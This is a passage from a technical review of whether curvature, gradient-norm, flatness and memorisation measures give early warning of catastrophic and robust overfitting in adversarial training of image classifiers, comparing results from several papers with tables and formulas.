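*SORA*'s account of the collapse explains why curvature measures might change earlier. A few batches before the collapse, the loss already bends sharply between the clean image and the attacked one, but the network still classifies the points in between correctly. Losses and gradients can change then, but accuracy at any distance can't change until the bend is large enough to cause errors.

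### Five measures in the same run

*SORA* is the only one of these papers to compare several of the signals on the same network, batch by batch. It tracks PertAlign, the GradAlign measure, the share of abnormal examples, the ELLE error and the KL divergence between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. The KL divergence measures how far the attack shifts the predicted class probabilities. The comparison covers one FGSM run on CIFAR-10 that collapsed and one run with the SORA training method that didn't.

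In the collapsing run, the signals changed in this order:

| Measure | First visible change | Extra computation per image |
|---|---|---|
| PertAlign | Around batch 3775 | Almost none |
| GradAlign measure | Around batch 3775 | One forward and backward pass |
| ELLE error | Around batch 3775, or later | Three forward passes |
| Gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy | Around batch 3825 | A PGD attack |
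| Share of abnormal examples | After the accuracies separate | Almost none |
| KL divergence | After the accuracies separate | At most one forward pass |

*SORA* is inconsistent about when the ELLE error reacts. The caption of its main figure lists the error among the measures that react later than PertAlign and GradAlign, but the appendix says it starts to rise at the same time and peaks much later. The appendix also says the error reacts before the collapse, and the introduction counts it among the possible early indicators.

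Both descriptions could fit the same curve, depending on whether one looks at the start of the rise or its peak. The plot doesn't resolve this, because *SORA* plots the logarithm of the ELLE error, shifted and scaled by hand to make the change visible. A practical alarm depends on when each measure crosses a threshold fixed in advance, and *SORA* sets no thresholds. The safest reading is that the ELLE error began to change at about the same time as the two cosines.

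This weakens *SORA*'s claim that PertAlign consistently gives an earlier warning than other measures. Even in the main figure, GradAlign starts to fall at the same batch. PertAlign's clear advantage over GradAlign and ELLE is that it takes little computation.

The order in which the measures changed otherwise agrees with the theory. The curvature signals moved first, and the share of abnormal examples rose only after PGD had begun to find errors. Lin and colleagues' results are also consistent with this order, since the number of abnormal examples rose while accuracy was falling.

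The claim that this indicator gives the earliest warning rests on this single collapsing run. All the measures changed smoothly in the one healthy run, which is reassuring, but one run can't establish a false-alarm rate, and *SORA* doesn't report one. The healthy run is also a favourable comparison because it was trained with the SORA method, which adjusts its step size specifically to avoid strong curvature. Ordinary FGSM runs that stay robust would be a harder test.

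Traces in the appendix to *SORA* show PertAlign falling along with PGD accuracy on other datasets, architectures and single-step training methods. In one trace, the network collapses, regains its robustness and collapses again, and PertAlign follows the same pattern. But the appendix describes the falls in PertAlign and robustness as concurrent, and it doesn't plot the other four measures. The traces therefore support using PertAlign to detect collapse in many settings, but they don't support the claim that it gives the earliest warning.

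### Fifty batches or three hundred?

In *SORA*'s run, the warning came about 50 batches before the accuracies separated, compared with the lead of 200–300 batches that Pan reported for the attack-direction cosine. With batches of 128 images, 50 batches is about an eighth of an epoch. A developer who checked only at the end of each epoch would have missed the warning, because the next check would have come about 85 batches after the separation.

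Part of the difference between the two figures may come from how each study dates the events. *SORA* judges by eye when the signals start to fall and when the accuracies separate. Pan smoothed his curves and took readings 50 batches apart, so the whole lead in *SORA*'s run would fit between two of his readings. The studies also track different cosines in different training runs, one in *SORA* and three in Pan's.

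Pan's saved checkpoints roughly fit a lead of 50 batches, but they are hard to reconcile with the longer lead he gives. Suppose that the cosine starts to fall just after the last healthy checkpoint and that PGD accuracy starts to fall 50 batches later, dropping steadily from 44% to zero over 75 batches. At the next checkpoint, 100 batches after the healthy one, accuracy would be about 15%, close to the 11% that Pan measured.

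The warning may be shorter than 50 batches at larger perturbation bounds. Lin and colleagues' network, trained at 16/255, lost its robustness in 18 batches, about a quarter of the time that Pan recorded at 8/255. Nobody has measured how early the curvature signals give warning of a collapse that fast. If the warning time shrinks in proportion, a monitor would have about a dozen batches to respond, and a reading every 50 batches would usually come too late. Only signals quick enough to compute in every batch, such as PertAlign and γ, would then be practical.

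### Linearity and robust overfitting

All the timing evidence above concerns sudden collapse. For robust overfitting, the few relevant results suggest that the loss can stay close to linear on the training images while the network does badly on new ones. Kim and colleagues trained networks with two-step PGD and TRADES that reached nearly 100% accuracy against PGD-7 on the training batches, with no distortion at any point. On test images, their final accuracies against PGD-50 were only 36.0% and 39.3%, so distortion on the training batches did not reveal the large gap between training and test accuracy. Kim and colleagues don't report the best test accuracy during training, so their results don't show how much robustness these networks had lost.

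Measures such as γ and the ELLE error may even improve as a network overfits, because both scale with the loss. Once the network fits its training images almost perfectly, the losses and gradients on those images are tiny, and so is any departure from a straight line, whatever the shape of the curve. Dividing the error by the expected increase in loss, ε‖g‖₁, would correct for this, but the ratio becomes unstable when the gradient is close to zero.

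As with the GradAlign penalty, avoiding catastrophic overfitting didn't prevent the slow decline in robust accuracy. In 200-epoch runs on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, neither ELLE nor ELLE-A suffered catastrophic overfitting, but ELLE-A finished with lower accuracy against PGD-20, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues attribute to robust overfitting.

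## Gradient size, curvature and flatness

Robust overfitting can occur even when the loss stays close to linear on the training images, so any warning of this slow decline in robustness has to come from other measurements. The main candidates are the size of the network's gradients, the curvature of the loss around each image and the flatness of the loss around the network's weights. The evidence comes from a few long training runs and from comparisons of many finished models.

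### Definitions and cost

The input-gradient norm is the length of the input gradient. It is large when a small change to the image can raise the loss a lot. Li and Spratling (2022), in *Understanding and combating robust overfitting via input loss landscape analysis and regularization*, add up the absolute values of the gradient's entries and average over images:

$$\text{IG} = \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x), y)\|_1$$

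The weight-gradient norm is the length of the gradient with respect to the weights, and it has two versions that can behave very differently. If g_i is the weight gradient on attacked image i in a batch of n, the batch norm and the per-sample norm are

$$\Big\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i\Big\| \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|g_i\|$$

If two images have gradients (3, 0) and (−3, 0), the norm of the batch gradient is 0 because the two cancel, but the per-sample norm is 3. The batch gradient can therefore be near zero even when the per-sample gradients are large and point in different directions.

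Input curvature is computed from the Hessian, whose eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. Li and Spratling sum the absolute values of the 20 largest eigenvalues. Because the Hessian misses sudden gradient changes in ReLU networks, they checked their measure against GradAlign and against a copy of the network with smooth units in place of ReLUs. All three followed the same trend during training.

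Flatness describes what happens to the loss when the weights move, not the image. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, write the robust loss R(θ) as the average loss under attack and measure how much it rises when a shift ν is added to the weights:

$$\text{average-case flatness} = \mathbb{E}_\nu[R(\theta+\nu)] - R(\theta)$$

$$\text{worst-case flatness} = \max_\nu R(\theta+\nu) - R(\theta)$$

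A larger flatness value means a sharper loss. Each layer's weights can be shifted by at most ξ times their norm. Random shifts can be as large as ξ = 0.5, but in the worst direction the loss rises quickly even at ξ = 0.005. The attack must be rerun from scratch for every shifted network, because perturbations made for the original weights are less effective against the new ones and make the loss look flatter than it is.

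Counting a forward and backward pass as one unit gives a rough comparison with the baseline of measuring robust accuracy:

| Measurement | Approximate units per image |
|---|---|
| Input-gradient norm | 1 |
| Per-sample weight-gradient norm on FGSM examples | 2 |
| PGD-10 accuracy | 10 |
| Average-case flatness, PGD-10 and ten random shifts | 110 |
| Input curvature, 20 eigenvalues with ten iterations each | 400 |

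Only the gradient norms take less computation than robust accuracy. Average-case flatness takes about eleven times as much as robust accuracy, and its second term is the robust loss of the current network. Measuring flatness on held-out images therefore includes computing the baseline signal, so flatness would have to change clearly earlier than that signal to be worth the extra computation.

### Why rescaling the weights can change flatness

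Some flatness measures can change even when the network's predictions do not. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, point out that multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten does not change the function a ReLU network computes.

A network with two weights is enough to show the problem. Let its output be b·max(0, ax), and let the loss at x = 1 be (output − 1)². Both settings below give the same output for every x, and their loss at x = 1 is zero:

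| Weights | Loss after adding 0.1 to b | Loss after raising b by 10% | Largest Hessian eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 4 |
| a = 10, b = 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 200 |

The second network looks a hundred times sharper than the first when measured with a fixed shift of 0.1, and fifty times sharper when measured by the largest eigenvalue. A shift proportional to the weight gives both networks the same measured sharpness, which is why Stutz and colleagues limit the shift relative to each layer.

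They found the same effect in a real network. The largest eigenvalue of its weight Hessian was 1990. It fell to 505 when they scaled the model up by a factor of two and rose to 7936 when they scaled it down by the same factor, but robustness did not change. If doubling the weights leaves the function unchanged, it divides every second derivative by four, which is close to what they measured. They also found no correlation between the largest eigenvalue and robustness.

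The weight-gradient norm has the same weakness, since doubling the weights without changing the function halves the gradient. The weights change size during training, so a slow drift in either quantity may reflect that rather than a change in robustness. The input-gradient norm and input curvature depend only on the function, so this rescaling doesn't affect them.

### Input gradients on training images and new images

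Li and Spratling trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, dropping the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150, and measured the norm of the input gradient on training and validation images. The two norms diverged after the first drop, and the norm on the training images fell late in training. The same divergence appeared in ordinary training, without adversarial examples. They say they can't explain it.

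Part of the explanation may be the way cross-entropy loss weights its gradients. With two classes, let z be the score of the correct class minus the score of the other, and p the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Then

$$\nabla_x \ell = -(1-p)\,\nabla_x z$$

so the gradient is small wherever the network is confident and right. Suppose that overfitting makes z four times as steep, with its slope going from 5 to 20. On a training image where p rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the norm falls from 0.5 to 0.2. On a misclassified new image where p falls from 0.3 to 0.1, it rises from 3.5 to 18. The same change in the network therefore moves the two norms in opposite directions.

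A falling gradient norm on training images mostly shows that the network is fitting them, which also happens while robust test accuracy is still improving. A widening difference between the norms on training and held-out images is more specific to overfitting, but a developer who has held-out images can attack them directly to measure robust accuracy.

The timing is also unclear. With this schedule, robust accuracy usually peaks shortly after the first learning-rate drop, about when the gradient norms separate. Li and Spratling smoothed their curves over five epochs and reported no lead time, so their results can't show whether the norms separated before or after the peak.

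### How curvature weakens adversarial training

Li and Spratling also propose a reason for robust overfitting to get worse as training continues. They start from the approximate loss on an attacked image, where g is the input gradient and H the Hessian:

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \sum_i g_i\delta_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}\delta_i\delta_j$$

Adversarial training lowers this expression, so it changes the gradients as well as reducing the clean loss. If a pixel has gradient 2 and the attack changes it by +1, their product is 2, and training lowers the product by shrinking the gradient. If the attack changes the pixel by −1, the product is −2, and training lowers it by making the gradient larger. Training on an attack that matches the signs of the gradients therefore keeps them small, while an attack that gets many signs wrong partly undoes this effect.

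The best change to a pixel based on its gradient may be the wrong one for the curvature terms that involve the same pixel, so an attack can't always match every term. As curvature grows, the best compromise becomes harder to find with a gradient-based attack, and training on the attack's examples regularises the gradients less.

Li and Spratling defined an attack's effectiveness as the rise in loss it causes, divided by the rise that PGD-50 causes. For example, if the clean loss is 0.5, the training attack raises it to 2.1 and PGD-50 raises it to 2.5, the effectiveness is 1.6/2.0, or 0.8. The training attack's effectiveness declined throughout adversarial training while curvature increased, even in runs without catastrophic overfitting.

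Starting from a robust model, they then weakened the PGD-20 perturbations by shrinking them or flipping some of their signs, and trained for one epoch. The weaker the perturbations, the more curved the loss became. They also altered the curvature of a trained network by adding noise to its weights. As curvature rose, both FGSM and PGD-10 tended to become less effective, with a larger drop for FGSM.

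These experiments support a feedback loop in which curvature weakens the attack and the weaker attack lets curvature grow, but they don't show how much of the decline in a normal run comes from that loop. Li and Spratling also attribute robust overfitting to the clean-loss part of the objective, because subtracting some of the clean loss during training narrowed the gap between training and test loss under attack. That evidence is weaker, since the subtraction may just have kept the network from fitting the training images as closely.

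A steady rise in curvature is hard to use as an early warning. It starts before robust accuracy peaks, but it doesn't show when a developer should act. The final level of curvature doesn't reliably indicate robust overfitting either. Li and Spratling trained smaller networks with PGD-10 and various methods for smoothing the loss, and measured curvature on test images at the end of training. The falls below are in AutoAttack accuracy from the best checkpoint to the last.

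| Training method | Fall in robust accuracy, points | Input-gradient norm | Input curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 6.08 | 30.90 | 0.117 |
| PGD-10 with GradAlign | 6.06 | 28.27 | 0.074 |
| PGD-10 with CURE (penalises changes in the gradient) | 3.86 | 17.90 | 0.020 |
| PGD-10 with teacher networks | 1.77 | 19.40 | 0.050 |
| PGD-10 with teacher networks and weight averaging | 0.32 | 16.79 | 0.042 |

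The CURE network had less than half the curvature of the network in the last row but lost twelve times as much robustness. GradAlign reduced curvature by more than a third but did not change the decline in robustness. A developer could not have used final curvature to tell how far the robustness of any of these networks had fallen from its peak.

### Weight gradients and the sudden collapse

The clearest result on weight gradients concerns catastrophic overfitting. In *Subspace Adversarial Training*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using FGSM with a random start, and tracked the per-sample gradient norm on one fixed batch of 256 training images. The norm stayed almost constant for 63 epochs, then jumped in epoch 64, when validation accuracy against PGD-20 dropped to zero.

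Training accuracy had levelled off before the collapse, which suggests that the batch gradient was small. The individual gradients were not small, so they must have mostly cancelled out. Li, Wu and colleagues interpret the jump as a loss of this cancellation when the network starts to fit individual examples.

They also recorded the norm after every batch of epoch 64, and describe its rise as closely coinciding with the fall in accuracy. On this evidence, which comes from a single collapse, the per-sample norm rises with the collapse and is flat beforehand, so it gives no early warning. When they repeated the epoch with a learning rate ten times lower, the network collapsed later and the norm rose more slowly.

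Clean accuracy on the training images also fell sharply during the collapse. This drop is easy to miss in a table of final results, because clean test accuracy is usually high by the end of training. Measuring clean training accuracy takes only a forward pass on a few unperturbed training images, but it too changed during the collapse, not before it.

Li, Wu and colleagues make the same claim for robust overfitting. They report that validation accuracy under attack deteriorated along with an abrupt increase in the per-sample norm. An abrupt increase is surprising when the accuracy declines slowly. It could instead be an effect of the first drop in the learning rate, which comes at about the same time. Separating the two explanations would require a run with a smooth learning-rate schedule.

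### Does flatness change before robust accuracy peaks?

Wu and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10 for 200 epochs. To track flatness, every 20 epochs they plotted how the robust loss changed as they moved the weights along a random direction. Robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 103. The loss was very flat before the peak and became sharper afterwards, as the robust generalisation gap widened. By the end, the network had 84% robust accuracy on the training images and 43% on the test images.

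Plots made 20 epochs apart can't show whether flatness changed before epoch 103. The learning rate also dropped at epoch 100, which could have affected both flatness and accuracy. Wu and colleagues found the same general pattern with other networks and datasets, and with cosine and cyclic schedules that have no sudden drop. That makes the association more convincing but doesn't show which change came first.

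Stutz and colleagues measured flatness numerically instead of relying on plots. They trained a ResNet-18 for 150 epochs, with the first learning-rate drop at epoch 60, and found that the loss landscape became sharper as robust loss rose on the test images and fell on the training images. Both average-case and worst-case flatness measures correlated clearly with test loss across the run. But this correlation does not show whether flatness or test loss changed first, and Stutz and colleagues describe the sharpening as happening during overfitting. Flatness clearly differs between the best and last checkpoints, but neither group shows that it can predict the peak.

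Flatness may also track the wrong quantity, because a measure based on loss can change a great deal while accuracy hardly changes. In the run by Stutz and colleagues, robust test loss climbed to about 4, although a classifier that gave all ten classes equal probability would have a loss of 2.3. Most of the excess came from images that the network misclassified with great confidence, and robust error rose much less. Stutz and colleagues also found that training with smoothed or noisy labels reduced the rise in robust loss without improving robust error to a similar degree.

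A flat loss isn't enough to make a network robust. Among the training methods that Wu and colleagues compared, early stopping gave the flattest loss and the smallest generalisation gap, but not the highest robust test accuracy. Training stopped when the network had reached about 60% robust accuracy on the training images, some 20 points below where it would have finished. Even an untrained network would have almost no gap, because it would do equally badly on training and test images.

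The normal level of sharpness also depends on the training method. *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* (2021) argues that adversarial training sharpens the loss in a simple linear classifier, and cites an earlier experiment in which robust networks had a sharper loss than ordinary ones. A sharpness threshold set using ordinary training could therefore flag a healthy adversarial run.

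Plots of the loss are an especially poor basis for a threshold. Stutz and colleagues found that using smaller batches or the Adam optimiser made a network more robust but made its loss look less flat. A network trained with Wu and colleagues' method for flattening the loss looked flat in random directions but very sharp in adversarial ones. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) shows a flatter loss for its own method than for plain adversarial training, but that method trains on softened labels, which may flatten the loss simply by making the network less confident.

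### A comparison of 1,344 finished models

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, tested whether such measures still track the robust generalisation gap when the training settings change. They trained 1,344 models on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, varying eight settings:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Architecture | ResNet-18, WRN-28-10, WRN-34-10 |
| Training method | Ordinary, PGD training, TRADES, MART |
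| Attack steps in training | 1, 10 |
| Optimiser | SGD, SGD with adversarial weight perturbation |
| Batch size | 32, 64, 128, 256 |
| Data augmentation | With, without |
| Extra training data | With, without |
| Early stopping | With, without |

MART is a variant of adversarial training that gives more weight to misclassified images, and WRN stands for Wide ResNet. The total matches a full grid in which ordinary training counts once instead of twice because it has no attack steps. By that count, 192 models had no adversarial training and 576 had only a single-step attack, so many of the networks had little or no robustness. The robust generalisation gap, measured with PGD-10, ranged from 0 to 70 points.

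Kim, Park and colleagues calculated 17 measures on the training images and repeated eight of them on attacked versions of those images. They compared each measure with the gap using Kendall's rank correlation τ. For every pair of models, this checks whether the model with the higher measure also has the larger gap. Without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

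A τ of 0.6 means that 80% of pairs are in the same order and 20% in the opposite order. The table gives τ for the main measures, first for all models and then for those with an average loss of at most 1.5 on attacked training images, a limit that excludes the least robust models. The last column uses only comparisons between models whose losses on attacked training images were within 0.1 of each other.

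| Measure on training images | All models | More robust models | Similar training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, attacked images | −0.78 | −0.76 | −0.12 |
| Probability margin, attacked images | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| Input-gradient norm, clean images | −0.42 | −0.63 | −0.35 |
| Path norm | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Boundary thickness | −0.02 | −0.50 | 0.06 |
| Average-case flatness | −0.36 | −0.15 | −0.12 |
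| Worst-case sharpness, clean images | −0.07 | −0.26 | −0.12 |
| Sensitivity to weight noise, attacked images | 0.59 | 0.26 | −0.19 |
| Weight-gradient norm, clean images | 0.07 | −0.34 | −0.06 |

The probability margin is the probability of the correct class minus that of the most likely wrong class. Path norm measures the overall size of a network's weights by squaring them, feeding in an image of ones and adding up the outputs. Boundary thickness is the distance over which predictions change between an image and its attacked version. Sensitivity to weight noise is one divided by the largest random noise that can be added to the weights before the error rises by ten points.

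The loss and the margin have the strongest correlations with the gap, but this follows partly from how the gap is defined. The gap is robust training accuracy minus robust test accuracy, and a network with a low loss on attacked training images has high robust training accuracy. At the other extreme, a network with no robustness has a high loss and a gap of zero. The correlation still helps show when training has gone too far. The models with the highest robust test accuracy had a training loss between 0.5 and 1.0 under attack, and models below that range tended to do worse on the test images.

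Among models with similar training loss, the input-gradient norm has the strongest correlation with the gap. The correlation is negative, so models with larger gradients on the training images have smaller gaps. This agrees with the split that Li and Spratling saw, although it seems to contradict the idea that large gradients make a network vulnerable. Overfitting shrinks the gradient on the training images, and all of these measurements used training images.

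Kim, Park and colleagues also confirmed the result on more than 100 published models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The input-gradient norm and the margin measures correlated with the gap on all three datasets.

### Which measures fail when the settings change

Kim, Park and colleagues used two further averages to find out when a measure works. For the first, they varied one setting while holding the rest fixed, calculated τ within each small group of models this produced, and averaged the results. For the second, they held one setting fixed and compared all the models that shared it. A measure can do well on one average and badly on the other, because a setting with a large effect on the gap can hide or reverse the trend within each group.

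No measure worked consistently when only one setting changed at a time. Even the loss on attacked images, the most consistent measure, had an average τ of −0.59 with a standard deviation of 0.69 when only the optimiser changed. Some of this variation comes from the method. The number of attack steps has only two values, so each group contains two models and τ can only be 1 or −1.

The product of the layers' weight norms is useful only for comparing models with the same architecture. Its logarithm was roughly between 50 and 100 for ResNet-18 and between 140 and 200 for WRN-28-10, so a comparison across architectures mostly reflects network size. Fixing the architecture raised τ from 0.18 to 0.37. Boundary thickness worked well for models trained with PGD, but not across PGD training, TRADES and MART together. The study that proposed it had compared only PGD-trained models.

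The flatness measures did worst. Most had correlations near zero, and the correlation for average-case flatness had the opposite sign from the one expected, with sharper models showing smaller gaps. Sensitivity to weight noise had a correlation of 0.59, but this fell to 0.26 when Kim, Park and colleagues left out the least robust models. They attribute the correlation to the difference between robust and non-robust models.

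Kim, Park and colleagues' result for average-case flatness can be partly reconciled with that of Stutz and colleagues, who compared flatness with robust loss on test images rather than with the generalisation gap. When Kim, Park and colleagues compared average-case sharpness with robust test accuracy, τ was −0.42, so flatter models tended to be more robust. Networks with no robustness can be sharp and still have no gap, which helps explain why the comparison with the gap gave the opposite sign to Stutz and colleagues' result.

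The same distinction matters for early warning, because a developer wants to know about robust test accuracy, not the gap. Kim, Park and colleagues fitted a formula to the more robust models, with G as the input-gradient norm and L as the loss on attacked training images:

$$\text{gap} \approx 57.32 - 514.11\,G - 23.87\,L$$

With G = 0.02 and L = 0.8, the formula predicts a gap of about 28 points. It accounted for 91% of the variation in the gap, but the same two measures accounted for only 9% of the variation in robust test accuracy. The best pair of measures that included the training loss accounted for 48% of the variation in robust test accuracy.

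### Why finished models can't establish a warning

Kim, Park and colleagues took one value from each finished model, so their data don't show the order of events within a run. For example, the number of parameters could correlate perfectly with the gap across models and still give no warning, because it never changes during training.

A measure can even fall during training when comparisons between finished models suggest it should rise. Suppose it falls from 10 to 8 in a run that loses two points of robust accuracy, and from 20 to 18 in a run that loses eight. The finished model with the higher value has the larger loss, so a developer might set an alarm for a rise. The alarm would not go off in either run, because the measure fell in both.

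Even a measure that perfectly tracked the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images would be an unreliable alarm. If robust accuracy rises from 50% to 60% on training images and from 45% to 50% on test images, the gap doubles, so the measure would raise a false alarm while the network improves. During catastrophic overfitting, PGD accuracy falls to nearly zero on both sets of images, so the gap shrinks and the measure would wrongly indicate an improvement.

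The loss range of 0.5 to 1.0 could give a rule for a single run, such as saving a checkpoint when the training loss under attack drops below 1.0. The loss is already in the training log, so this would take no extra computation. But the range comes from models with different architectures, amounts of data and training methods, and nobody has reported whether robust accuracy peaks within it in repeated runs of one setup.

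### Gradient-weight alignment

Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2025), in *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks*, propose a stopping signal for ordinary training that needs no validation images. For each training image, they take the cosine between the direction in which that image would push the weights and the weights themselves:

$$\gamma_i = \cos(-\nabla_\theta \ell_i,\ \theta)$$

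The idea comes from a theoretical result that, on perfectly classifiable data, the gradient and the weights eventually line up. An image with a negative γ is pulling against what the network has learned, and in a dataset with wrong labels, almost all the images with negative scores that they inspected were mislabelled. The overall measure divides the average by a correction for extreme values:

$$\text{GWA} = \frac{\text{mean}(\gamma)}{\text{excess kurtosis}(\gamma) + 1.2}$$

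Excess kurtosis is zero for a normal distribution and larger when a few images have unusually extreme scores. If the mean score is 0.2, GWA is 0.17 when the excess kurtosis is 0 and 0.05 when it is 3. Hölzl and colleagues use only the weights of the final layer, where a simple formula gives each image's gradient. On ImageNet, computing GWA this way added about 2.5 seconds per epoch, compared with 16 seconds for checking a validation set made from 1% of the data.

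On CIFAR-10 and two versions of it with wrong labels, selecting the epoch with the highest GWA, ignoring the first 10% of training, gave test accuracy about 0.4 points higher on average than selecting it with a 10% validation set. Some of the gain may come from having more images to train on. In a run that overfitted to wrong labels, GWA had a rank correlation of 0.97 with validation accuracy. The weight-gradient norm had a correlation of only 0.24 with validation accuracy but 0.90 with training accuracy, which is further evidence that gradient size mainly reflects how well the network fits its training images.

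Hölzl and colleagues report no tests on adversarially trained models. Their robustness tests use blur, noise, weather effects and similar image corruptions, which don't adapt to the network as an attack does. A version of their measure for adversarial training would be easy to compute, because training already passes the attacked images through the final layer. At first it would be used to choose a checkpoint, as held-out accuracy is, rather than to forecast a decline.

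One of their own experiments suggests caution about GWA. They trained a network on completely random labels, which it could only memorise. GWA rose sharply as memorisation began and declined later, although the network never did better than guessing on new images. A network that starts to memorise attacked training images could therefore show rising GWA just as its robustness on new images begins to fall.

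## Memorised examples and lost class features

Several explanations of robust overfitting are based on a change in what the network learns from its training images. Each involves something a developer could track, such as the loss on individual examples or the features the network uses for more than one class. Most of the evidence concerns robust overfitting, which develops slowly, but two of the studies also covered sudden collapse.

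### Hard examples and their labels

Training labels are normally one-hot, meaning they give all the probability to one class, such as 1 for cat and 0 for everything else. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, argue that such labels are too confident for some attacked images. If a clean image of a cat already lies near the boundary between cat and dog, the right prediction for its attacked version may be 60% cat, and training the network to predict 100% is like training it on a wrong label. In their account, the network fits the easy examples first and later memorises the hard ones, which makes it less robust on new images.

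A developer would monitor the loss on each attacked training image. Dong and colleagues trained two networks from different random seeds and ranked all the training images by this loss. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.85, so about 92% of pairs of images were in the same order in both. The dataset therefore largely determines which examples are hard, and a developer could identify them in one run and track them in the next. But the correlation doesn't show when a network memorises these examples, or that memorising them reduces its robustness.

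Changing the labels provides a more direct test. Dong and colleagues used temporal ensembling, which keeps a running average p_i of the network's predictions for each clean training image and updates it every epoch:

$$p_i \leftarrow 0.9\,p_i + 0.1\,f_\theta(x_i)$$

The training loss then includes a penalty for moving the prediction on the attacked image x_i′ away from that average:

$$\ell(f_\theta(x_i'), y_i) + w\,\|f_\theta(x_i') - \hat{p}_i\|^2$$

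Here p̂_i is the average rescaled to sum to 1, and w sets the strength of the penalty. If the network has usually given an image 60% cat and 40% dog, the penalty discourages it from becoming certain. They compared this with other methods by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and measuring accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Training method | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint | Fall in points |
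|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 with one-hot labels | 47.74% | 41.84% | 5.90 |
| Label smoothing | 49.02% | 44.39% | 4.63 |
| Co-teaching | 49.60% | 48.49% | 1.11 |
| Temporal ensembling | 50.59% | 49.62% | 0.97 |

Label smoothing takes some probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly over the others. It removed only about a fifth of the decline, which makes sense if the right amount of smoothing differs from image to image. Co-teaching trains two networks, and each selects examples with apparently clean labels for the other to train on.

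Temporal ensembling clearly reduces robust overfitting, but it keeps the network's predictions close to its earlier ones on every image, not only the hard ones, so it might work by slowing late training in general. The experiment supports the idea that overconfidence contributes to the decline in robustness, but it doesn't show that a few hard examples cause it.

### Random labels and unstable gradients

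Dong and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with completely random labels, which a network can only memorise. TRADES reached nearly 100% accuracy on the attacked training images, but ordinary PGD training failed to learn the labels at all. Both methods used the same architecture, so a lack of capacity can't explain the failure.

They attribute it to unstable weight gradients. Suppose that moving an image by a distance d changes the weight gradient of its loss by at most Kd. An attacked image is at most ε from the clean one, so replacing the clean image with the attacked one changes the gradient by at most εK. Comparing two sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂, involves two such replacements. If G_adv and G_clean are the weight gradients on the attacked and clean image, then

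$$\|G_{adv}(\theta_1) - G_{adv}(\theta_2)\| \le \|G_{clean}(\theta_1) - G_{clean}(\theta_2)\| + 2\epsilon K$$

The last term doesn't shrink as the two sets of weights get closer. A tiny update can therefore change the gradient abruptly, because the attack may switch to a different perturbation. In the random-label runs, gradients on the same data agreed less between successive epochs under PGD training than under TRADES. PGD training did converge when Dong and colleagues started with the loss on clean images and gradually shifted to attacked ones.

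This instability has not been shown to warn of robust overfitting. With the correct labels, PGD training and TRADES both fit the training set almost perfectly, and both can overfit. The agreement between successive gradients explains a difference between the two methods that appears only with random labels, and Dong and colleagues don't test whether that agreement changes before robust accuracy peaks.

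Some of the random-label networks had smaller weight norms and lower input curvature than networks trained on correct labels, even though they had learned nothing that applied to new images. A developer therefore can't take a low value of either complexity measure as evidence that a network hasn't memorised its training data.

### Examples that suddenly become easy

Memorisation should also show up as a sudden rise in confidence. *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting* (Lin, Han and colleagues, 2023) describes "over-memorisation", in which a network suddenly becomes confident about certain training examples and stays confident even after they are removed from the training set.

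The clearest demonstration comes from ordinary training without attacks. Shortly after the first drop in the learning rate, the share of training images with a loss below 0.2 suddenly rose by 20%. A loss of 0.2 corresponds to a probability of 82% for the correct class. Lin and colleagues then left out different groups of these confident examples for the rest of training:

| Examples left out | Gap between training and test accuracy, points |
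|---|---|
| None | 4.84 |
| All confident examples | 4.63 |
| Only those already confident before the drop | 5.57 |
| Only those that became confident after it | 4.42 |

Leaving out the newly confident examples helped, but leaving out the others hurt. When Lin and colleagues removed all the confident examples, the average loss on the newly confident ones rose by only 0.01, so the network retained them without further training on them. The comparison isolates one group of examples well, but the effects are all smaller than one point.

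In adversarial training, the share of confident examples also jumped at the onset of both robust overfitting and catastrophic overfitting. Lin and colleagues ranked the training images by clean loss and by loss under attack, then divided each ranking into ten equal groups. The most confident groups in the two rankings overlapped by about 90%. Clean loss is therefore enough to identify these examples, and tracking it takes one forward pass per image. Measuring the share that is confident under attack takes almost no extra computation, because training already calculates those losses.

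Lin and colleagues describe the jump as coinciding with the onset, so it hasn't been shown to give early warning. In PGD training, the learning rate drops at about the same time, which could cause both the jump and the decline. Their single-step training used a cyclic schedule with no sudden drop, so that explanation doesn't apply to the collapse, but the jump still coincided with the loss of robustness.

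The jump also does little to predict how much robustness a network will lose. In the ordinary training run, test error rose only from 4.70% at its best to 4.84% at the end. In PGD training on CIFAR-10, accuracy against PGD-20 fell by seven points alongside a similar jump. An alarm based on the share of confident examples could therefore go off in a run that loses almost no accuracy.

### Removing the confident examples

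Lin and colleagues tested their explanation in adversarial training by skipping images with a low clean loss after epoch 100. In a separate experiment, they kept those images but applied random transformations, such as changes of colour or angle, until the loss rose above the threshold or they reached a limit on the number of attempts. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three seeds:

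| Training method | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, last | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
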